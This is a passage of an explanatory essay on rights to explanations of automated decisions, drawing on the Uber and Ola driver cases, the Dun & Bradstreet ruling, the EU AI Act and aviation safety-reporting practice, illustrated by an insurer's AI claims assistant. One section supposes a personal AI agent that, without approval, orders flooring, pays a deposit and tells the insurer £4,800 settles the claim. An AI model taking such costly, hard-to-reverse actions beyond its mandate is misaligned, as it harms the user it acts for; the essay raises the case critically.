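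The same court ruled that day on two other requests for records. Six British drivers wanted to know how Uber matched passengers with drivers, set fares and calculated ratings. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about their "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) reports that the court largely granted the requests. The companies had to disclose which factors they used in each kind of decision and the factors' relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

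The court also held that a PDF did not satisfy the drivers' right to receive certain data in machine-readable form, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case. A driver will struggle to use a PDF to check whether fares fell over 3,000 trips.

The drivers did not get the records immediately after winning in court. Their union, ADCU, complained in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber had supplied more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as "nothing more than a symbolic act". ADCU was not neutral, but in October 2023 a court agreed that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. By then the penalties, at €4,000 a day, had reached €584,000. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the judge said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to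 avoid revealing its business model.

### What a useful explanation contains

The leading EU ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her a poor credit risk. When CK asked how the rating was reached, D&B told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

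An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that D&B owed CK a better explanation or better reasons for withholding one. D&B sent her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that she could check this information, D&B would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

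The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data D&B had used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

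The Court's suggestion would work well for the kitchen floor claim. If the insurer wrote that it would have paid had the evidence pointed to a burst hose, the claimant could reply the same day that page two did point to one, whereas a letter saying that the assistant had given weight to staining and damp would only let the claimant disagree. But the insurer would have to choose the right fact to vary, because a letter explaining that the claim would have succeeded with less staining in the photographs might be true but would be useless to the claimant.

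An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. CK had good reason to suspect hers, since a person with very good credit doesn't normally fail a credit check for a payment of €10 a month. The Court held that D&B had to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the result it had given her. But the Court did not give her a general right to see other people's scores so that she could verify the calculation herself.

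D&B had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected that approach because national law can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance. The Amsterdam judges had similarly ruled that Uber and Ola couldn't refuse access completely, since the companies could have disclosed part of the information.

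This protects secrets without letting a company be the only judge of them. But somebody first has to bring the dispute to the authority or the court. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's favour on the principle more than five years after the Austrian ruling that D&B owed her an explanation.

### Explanations when a person makes the final decision

Article 15(1)(h) is much less useful to people when a human really decided their case with an AI system's help. The Amsterdam appeal court ruled that the right applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because the article requires information "at least in those cases", which doesn't exclude others. He also notes that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling concerned only automated decisions under Article 22, so it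 didn't settle the disagreement.

When Metikoš wrote, the draft EU AI Act had no right to an explanation for the people affected, but Article 86 of the final *EU AI Act* includes one. It applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if a conscientious human made it.

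Article 86 covers a narrower list of systems. Someone refused a bank loan after an AI credit check could use it, but a home insurance claimant couldn't, even in the EU.

The starting date of this right is also unclear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. On that reading, the right already applies. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. Until this is settled, a refused borrower would be wise to rely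 on the GDPR as well.

### From an explanation to a new decision

The kitchen claimant may get further with the ordinary right of access to personal data, which doesn't depend on whether the decision was automated. The insurer should send a copy of the personal information in the claim file. If the copy includes what the assistant received, the claimant will see only one of the two pages they uploaded. The insurer could argue that an entry in an import log isn't the claimant's personal data, so it is sensible to ask specifically for the report as the assistant received it.

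The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. For the claimant, this means getting the insurer to replace a summary that suggests a slow leak. But the claimant won't be paid for the floor unless someone also decides the claim again.

The claimant should send page two directly to a person, because the portal could lose it again. The second handler needs the complete file and the authority to pay. BDK Advokati likewise says that human intervention in automated decisions requires someone who has all the relevant data and is competent to change the decision.

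British law is oddly uneven about human review. If the police take a significant automated decision and withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, the 2025 Act requires them to reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". It requires an insurer only to let the claimant obtain "human intervention". A court might well expect that intervention to be meaningful too, but an insurer could argue that the wording requires less.

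If the insurer still refuses, the claimant can make a data protection complaint, which may produce missing information or a correction. Britain has had a statutory process for these complaints since 19 June 2026, as Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes. The claimant can also go to an ombudsman or a court, which can consider whether the policy covers the leak and whether the insurer should pay. For this, the claimant needs the reasons as they stood on the day of the refusal, much as a defendant may need the first AI draft of a police report.

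### When a supplier holds the evidence

The phone company refused CK a contract based on a score that D&B had calculated. Without the SCHUFA ruling, the phone company could say that it didn't know the logic behind the score, and D&B could say that it hadn't made a decision. The ruling treats an influential score as a decision, so the company that knows how it produced the score has to explain it.

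Explaining a decision is harder for a company that gets its AI from a supplier. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, write that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or settings used for a particular result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host. Without version records and change logs, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced a contested decision.

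The insurer has the evidence about page two because the fault was in its own import service. But suppose the supplier had added an instruction to treat staining as a sign of a gradual leak, then removed it in May, all without telling the insurer. The insurer could describe its claims policy in detail and still be unable to explain what happened in April. The claimant has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name.

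Under Article 86, the deployer must explain the decision, regardless of who holds the logs. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. That description is realistic for engineering, but it does little to help someone find out why they were refused a loan.

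The insurer therefore has to secure the evidence before it signs the contract. The contract could require the supplier to return a version number with every recommendation, notify the insurer when instructions change, keep old configurations for as long as customers can sue, and answer questions about a disputed case within a set number of days. If the supplier won't disclose its instructions to the insurer, the contract could at least require it to preserve them for a regulator or a court. An insurer that can't get even this should probably not use the assistant for refusals.

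### Appeals and the error rate

Three of the four drivers in the Uber case about account closures won their argument on appeal. All four had gone to court with an organisation's support, so the result doesn't show that 75% of Uber's account closures were unlawful. It is easier to make the mistake of generalising from appeals to all decisions when a company reports hundreds of appeals instead of four.

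Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims in a year. Five hundred people appeal and 300 win, so the reversal rate is 60%. The true error rate could still be low or very high:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 (5%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Wrong refusals that people appeal | 300 | 300 |
| Correct refusals that people appeal | 200 | 200 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 60% |

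Two insurers can publish identical appeal figures even if most people with a good case appeal at one, while nine out of ten such people at the other give up or never realise that something went wrong.

If every appeal ended correctly, the 300 reversals would put the error rate at 3% or more. But nobody has checked the 9,500 unchallenged refusals, and in principle all of them could be wrong, so the upper limit is 98%. The insurer can narrow this range by rereading a random sample of the unchallenged refusals. If it read 300 and found six errors, or 2%, it could estimate about 190 errors among the 9,500. Adding the 300 reversals gives 490 errors, a rate of about 5%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 7%.

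Appeals don't always end correctly. An insurer may pay a weak claim to avoid a dispute, or reverse a reasonable refusal because the claimant has sent new evidence. It may also uphold a bad refusal because the second handler has the same incomplete file. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeals process was poor.

There are too few public figures on Uber for even this kind of estimate. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports Uber's statements that drivers can dispute suspensions and that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. To judge the appeals process, an outsider would also need to know how many of those drivers disputed the decision and how many got their accounts back.

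### Who has to do the work?

All these rights put much of the burden on someone who has already lost money or a job. CK had to complain to the data protection authority, wait while D&B fought the authority's order in court, and then go to court herself to get the ruling enforced. Cobbe and colleagues criticize explanations for shifting work onto the people affected, and that criticism applies even more strongly to lawsuits.

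Workers' organisations made a similar objection in 2021, when the court in Amsterdam required drivers to be more specific about the data they wanted. Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands* reported that they feared the rulings would "unduly put the burden of proof on workers". The complaint was fair, because a driver who has never seen Uber's records can't easily name the ones that matter.

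People don't have to use their rights alone. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data, brought the 2023 appeals in support of union members, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a book chapter on the cases, treats them as strategic litigation, in which workers used individual data rights to challenge an imbalance of power. Pooled trip records from several hundred drivers might also show whether the software gives some drivers better work than others, which one driver's records won't show.

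Collective complaints can also bring in a regulator with stronger powers. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for closing or suspending accounts without human involvement. Under the GDPR, an authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, so the drivers didn't have to work out which records to request.

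The decisions dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber denies having automated permanent closures and plans to appeal, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn large fines after years of appeals. The fine doesn't compensate any drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

Insurance claimants seldom have a union. Those whose plumber's reports lost a page don't know about each other, and only the insurer can find them all, by searching its logs. An ombudsman who received three similar complaints could press the insurer to run that search.

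### When the AI agent is your own

A person can also need records of an AI system that acted on their behalf. Suppose the insurer finally pays, and the claimant asks a personal AI agent to arrange a new kitchen floor. The claimant comes home to find that the agent has been busy:

| What the agent did | How the claimant can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Saved three quotes from floor fitters | Delete them |
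| Ordered oak boards for £2,900 | Cancel before dispatch; after that, return them, perhaps at a cost |
| Paid one fitter a £400 deposit | Ask for a refund, which may depend on the fitter's terms |
| Told the insurer that £4,800 settles the whole claim | Send a correction, although the insurer may already have closed the claim |

The claimant needs a history in roughly this form. Few people would find the email to the insurer in a developer's log of 600 tool calls, though the log might contain the same facts. Each entry should show what changed outside the agent, what it cost, whether the claimant had approved it, and how long they have to reverse it. Each entry should also link to the full log in case the claimant has a dispute with the shop or the agent's provider.

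Chan proposes that the companies that run agents keep activity logs, so that users can discover important actions they never approved. The companies could also hold payments above a certain amount until the user approves them. People who run agents on their own computers would have to set up the logging themselves, and some won't. Chan also warns that these logs can reveal a great deal about users. Companies could limit this by recording that an agent used a tool, but not exactly what it sent. That protects privacy but could make actions harder to reverse, since the claimant can't easily cancel the order for the oak boards without the order number. It might be better to let the claimant keep the details and give the company only a summary.

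Being able to stop an agent is not enough either. Bengio and colleagues list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including interruptibility and legibility but not reversibility. If the claimant had pressed stop after the third action, the agent would not have written to the insurer, but the boards would still be on order and the deposit paid.

An agent can make some actions easier to reverse by choosing a shop with free cancellation or delaying an email for ten minutes. If reversing an action depends on someone else's goodwill, as with the deposit and the settlement, the agent should ask first. The request also has to be specific. The claimant could not have known from "Contact the insurer?" that they were about to give up any further claim for the floor.

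## What happens when records kept for learning are also used to judge people?

The insurer's logs show that the handler confirmed the refusal in 58 seconds, but only the handler knows why it was so quick. Perhaps the handler had 30 more claims to clear before lunch, or the assistant's summaries had been right so often that the team had stopped opening the attachments. An honest explanation would help the service owner prevent the next wrong refusal. It would also give a manager grounds for a disciplinary warning, so a sensible handler may say as little as possible.

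The insurer can't solve this by promising staff that nothing they do will have consequences. Some conduct deserves discipline, and the claimant, who went without £4,800, can reasonably expect to know what happened.

### The practitioner survey

The survey by Chappidi and colleagues gives some idea of what people do when their employer keeps records of their work. The researchers used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit 400 working professionals with software development experience for a short screening survey. They invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems to take the full survey, and stopped when 100 had completed it. These 100 people came from 21 countries and included developers, consultants and data analysts. Most had no more than five years' experience.

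Respondents could choose several reasons why their organisation kept records:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Verify correct operation or find faults | 65% |
| Provide support | 53% |
| Verify appropriate use | 51% |
| Monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

If all 100 answered this question, at least 21 chose both the system's performance and the staff's, because 74 and 47 add up to 121. Those organisations used records to improve software and to judge people, though not necessarily the same records for both purposes.

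Fifty-eight percent of respondents said record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of those 58 people thought the changes were positive. They mentioned better compliance, staff wellbeing and efficiency. One wrote that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

However, 23% said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some respondents described colleagues who became depressed or less active at work, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another had seen people make "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and change it back after the audit. An auditor who checked the data only on the day of the audit would have found nothing wrong. If the software logged every edit in a record that staff couldn't alter, a compliance team could look for bulk changes shortly before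 and after each audit.

The story about the audit comes from one anonymous respondent, and the paper offers no independent evidence for it. The percentages also need caution, because the participants had chosen to join an online research platform and the researchers relied on their word about their experience. A junior developer may not know why senior management wants certain records or how other departments avoid them, and people hide evasion, so respondents may have missed some of it. Even in a random sample of 100, a result of 23% would be compatible with a true share of about 15% to 32%. The survey is decent evidence that evasion happens in a variety of workplaces, but poor evidence of how often. It also doesn't establish that fear of punishment was the main cause, since one respondent blamed a lack of computer skills.

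### Accountability capture

Chappidi and colleagues explain these reactions with an idea they call accountability capture. It builds on Philip Agre's 1993 work, which used "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. An organisation studies an activity, divides it into units, defines how the units fit together, and gets people to work in that pattern. It then sets up ways to record the work and uses the records to adjust the pattern. Accountability capture is this process applied to records meant to help somebody hold the organisation to account. The work changes to suit the records, sometimes in ways nobody wanted.

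Suppose the insurer decides that a proper review means opening every document, and programs the claims system to reject a confirmation until the handler has done so. A handler in a hurry will click through the documents without reading them. A compliance analyst could see from the old log that the handler had not opened page one, but the new log would list it as opened, making it harder to tell that nobody had read it.

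Chappidi and colleagues give the example of employers who count how often staff swipe a badge at the office door. Some employees swipe in and leave soon afterwards, which is called "coffee badging". Amazon reportedly responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which meant also tracking when people left. The insurer could respond to fast clicking by tracking how far handlers scroll, but handlers would presumably learn to scroll without reading.

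Capture can also do good. When people document their reasons more carefully because somebody may ask for them, an accountability scheme is working as intended.

### Confidential reports to NASA

Aviation has dealt with this conflict for about half a century. In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a voluntary programme for reporting safety problems. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, to keep reporters anonymous and encourage more people to come forward. NASA employs retired air traffic controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots to run its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

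The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA removes identities from safety reports. Each report includes a strip that identifies the sender, which NASA can use to ask for more detail. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that might identify the sender or other people in the report. The FAA promises not to seek these identities or use the reports for enforcement, and says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

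The immunity is more limited than the confidentiality. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, it can still investigate and formally find that a pilot broke the rules. It will waive the fine or licence suspension only if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years
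- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

NASA forwards reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so the confidential system mainly covers slips and near misses. This limits the comparison with insurance, because a wrong refusal has already cost the claimant money by the time a handler reports it.

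### Routine flight-data review

The insurer's logs are more like the data that airliners record automatically. Under a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline analyses data from ordinary flights to find risks before they cause an accident. For example, software might flag every approach on which an aircraft descended faster than 1,000 feet per minute.

According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which is still active guidance, the software hides details that could identify the crew. A gatekeeper, typically a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can look up those details for a limited time. The airline can contact a pilot about an event only if the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally makes the contact. IFALPA's *Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)*, a template from the international pilots' federation, would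 keep notes of any follow-up in a confidential database, not in the pilot's file.

Airlines lose little by hiding pilots' names. The FAA says that combined data from many flights have been more useful than detailed data from one flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. If all types of aircraft descend too fast at one airport, the approach procedure is more likely to be the cause than any one pilot. The insurer could also trace 40 missing pages to the import service without looking up any handler.

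The FAA's regulation *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must share combined data and report each correction it makes to the FAA. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to correct a safety problem. An insurer could adopt the same condition, so that its claims department keeps its protection only while it corrects the problems it finds.

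Many of those involved seem satisfied with the arrangement. PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026) reports 57 existing programmes and 12 new ones. The pilots' union ALPA (2026) supports the FAA's continued collection of information about these programmes.

### Just culture and its limits

European aviation law calls this approach just culture. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers may not penalise staff because of information in a safety report, whether they wrote the report or a colleague mentioned them in it.

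The protection ends in cases of wilful misconduct. It also ends if somebody seriously disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails to take the care that the situation evidently requires, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and neither is a bad outcome alone. The regulation doesn't apply to insurers, but its test can help sort different versions of the handler's conduct:

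| What the handler did | Likely result under the aviation test |
|---|---|
| Relied on the summary, as the training taught, and had no idea that page two existed | Protected |
| Skipped the attachments to meet a speed target, as most of the team did | Disputed |
| Saw "page 1 of 2", realised that page two could decide the claim, and refused it anyway | Probably not protected |
| Edited the record after a complaint to make it look as if both pages had been read | Not protected |

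The handler who skips attachments to meet a target is the difficult case. The claims manual requires handlers to read every document, so a strict manager could call this a wilful violation. But if nobody could meet the insurer's target while following the manual, disciplining one handler would not fix the cause. The insurer should first ask who set the target and whether they knew what it required.

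People can disagree about such cases even when they apply the same words. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a Lund University thesis, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends. The EU regulation requires each organisation to write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. An insurer could do the same, and include examples like those in the table, before it has to judge a real handler.

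### Does protection increase reporting?

The main argument for protection is that many problems stay hidden unless the people involved mention them, as the Luxembourg government's *Just Culture* points out. *AC 120-66C*, the FAA's guidance on airline staff reporting programmes, similarly says that much of the safety data from these programmes "would otherwise be unobtainable".

The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) shows that the EU's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015, when the regulation began to apply, and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of roughly 45%. Some of the increase may have come from growing air traffic and from new reporting duties for organisations that the earlier EU directive had not covered. Most countries did not separate voluntary from mandatory reports in their databases, so nobody can tell how much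 of the increase came from people who felt safer reporting. Eleven countries had not designated the body that was supposed to enforce the regulation's protection for people who report.

The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission thinks the regulation probably helped, but accepts that it can't separate the regulation's effect from those of other safety measures.

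The history of FOQA is more direct evidence about motives. Before the 2001 rule, airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless the FAA made the protection legally binding. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the programmes were voluntary, so they could have carried out the threat. Radiology departments that replaced scoring with peer learning also received many more case submissions, although they changed several other things at the same time.

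This evidence supports stronger protection for what people volunteer than for what software logs automatically. The insurer will have a record of the 58-second confirmation whether or not the handler cooperates. Protection might persuade the handler to explain it, or to report something that no log contains, such as that colleagues habitually trust the summaries. It might also make handlers less tempted to click through documents just so the log shows they opened them. The insurer should therefore protect the handler's explanation most strictly, while letting supervisors and quality reviewers use the logs for their ordinary work.

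### When secrecy protects the organisation

The FAA's protection for flight data covers the airline as well as its pilots. US law, in *Title 49—Transportation*, also limits disclosure of voluntary safety reports and flight data, and the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) applies such protection to information from approved programmes. AVweb's *FOQA* lists discovery in civil lawsuits, where one side must hand documents to the other, among the reasons for resistance to the programmes. But discovery may be an injured passenger's only way to find out what the airline knew.

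An insurer could easily abuse such secrecy. It could call its investigation of the missing pages a learning exercise and repair the import service without telling any of the 40 claimants. It would then keep any money it should have paid them.

That is a good reason not to keep the whole event secret, but a weaker reason not to keep a person's report confidential. The FAA can still act on evidence from other sources, and ASRS does not protect reports of accidents. The EU regulation restricts the use of reports against staff in disciplinary and administrative proceedings, and lets each country decide whether to extend that protection to civil and criminal proceedings. It also requires countries to publish a yearly safety review with combined, anonymised information. The public can learn from that review, but an injured passenger still needs the facts about their own flight.

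### What prompts and traces reveal about people

Flight data mostly describe an aircraft, whereas AI logs often contain what people typed. The handler's prompts might reveal that the handler doesn't understand clause 4.2, asked for a kinder letter out of sympathy for the claimant, or has a hospital appointment on Thursday. If the insurer uses an agent, the agent's trace may also include everything it opened, such as the claimant's bank details or a photograph of the kitchen with a child in it. A service owner looking for lost pages doesn't need any of this information, but a curious manager could read all of it.

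In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their organisations recorded information about users, and 29% said they recorded information about employees of other organisations. Only 18% agreed that possible re-use of the data was a concern. Chappidi and colleagues accept that some monitoring of staff is part of accountability, especially in dangerous work such as flying, but warn that people in low-paid or insecure jobs are most at risk from excessive monitoring.

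Outsiders may also want the logs. One respondent worried that leaked records would help competitors, and another that a cloud provider might use them for its own purposes. Logging software can also make systems vulnerable, as in 2021, when a flaw in log4j, a popular logging tool, put many systems at risk.

Data protection law generally expects organisations to collect personal data for a specific purpose, to collect no more than they need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. But a reviewer may not know until next year which detail will matter, so organisations may be tempted to keep everything. The GDPR requires records of how an organisation processes personal data, but it doesn't permit keeping the data itself forever without a reason. One respondent mistakenly believed that the GDPR and other rules require "endless retention of business activity records". Other laws, including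 the EU AI Act, set minimum retention periods for some logs, so an organisation can break the law by deleting records too early or keeping them too long.

Deleting data for privacy can make unfairness harder to detect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a legal case about face recognition by South Wales Police, in which deleting images of people the system had not recognised made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. If the insurer removed postcodes from its refused claims, it could no longer check whether the assistant refuses more claims from certain neighbourhoods. It could instead run that check every month, keep the totals and delete the postcodes. But a reviewer who later suspected a different kind of unfairness might not be able to test for it.

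### Testing the remedies on the handler's record

Suppose the handler learns about page two and tells the service owner, "I stopped opening attachments in March. The summaries were always right, and my manager wanted 60 claims a day." This statement is more useful than the whole activity log, and the handler could lose their job for making it.

The insurer could store the statement in a learning database, separate from the claim file and the handler's personnel file. Several insurers could also pay an outside body to hold such statements, as NASA does for aviation. Either arrangement would protect the handler's statement, but the decision record would still show the one-minute review. The claimant and the ombudsman need that record, so it has to stay in the claim file, where the manager can read it too. To protect the handler, the insurer would therefore also have to limit what managers may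 do with the claim file.

Restricting access to the statement by role would help. Staff could choose an experienced colleague as gatekeeper. That person would know the handler's name and decide whether anyone needed to ask more questions. Everyone else on the learning team would see only that a handler had stopped opening attachments. In a team of six, though, people might guess who the handler was. The European Commission found the same problem with anonymised reports in small organisations. The insurer could wait for similar statements from other teams before circulating them, but that would delay the repair. The insurer would also need to log who opens the statements and have somebody outside the claims department check that log.

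Next, the insurer could agree with staff, in writing, what it may use each record for. The FAA describes agreements between airlines and pilots' unions as crucial for winning pilots' support. Such an agreement might let the insurer coach the handler and question the manager about the target of 60 claims, but not issue a warning based on the statement or the 58 seconds alone. If a quality reviewer separately found that the handler had ignored repeated alerts about missing pages, the insurer could act on that evidence. However, the insurer would be interpreting its own promise. The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body* describes an official body to which aviation staff can complain if their employer breaks the rules. The handler would need something similar, perhaps a union or an outside arbitrator. Even then, a court could still order the insurer to produce the statement.

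The two stores need different time limits. The insurer could delete the link between the statement and the handler after 30 days, when the follow-up is complete, and keep the lesson about attachments. Deleting the decision record that soon would protect the handler but disadvantage the claimant, who may not complain until later. The decision record must also keep the handler's number, in case somebody disputes the handler's authority to refuse the claim. A reporting deadline, such as the 10 days that ASRS allows, would also help by giving handlers a reason to report promptly instead of waiting to see whether the claimant complains.

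Finally, the insurer should tell the claimant that page two never reached the assistant, that the handler opened neither page, and that the insurer will now reconsider the claim with the full report. It should also write to the other 39 claimants it harmed, without waiting for them to use their access rights. None of them needs the handler's name or exact words to get a new decision.

The target of 60 claims a day is harder to deal with because the insurer learned of it from a confidential statement. Knowing about the target would help the claimant argue that no real review took place, and hiding it would protect the manager more than the handler. The insurer should look for the target in work schedules or emails and disclose it from those. If the manager only mentioned it aloud, the insurer may have no other source. It should therefore tell staff from the start that it will keep their names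 and words confidential where the law allows, but will pass on facts that affect a customer's claim. Some handlers will say less as a result, but otherwise the insurer could hide a fact from a claimant by learning it in confidence.
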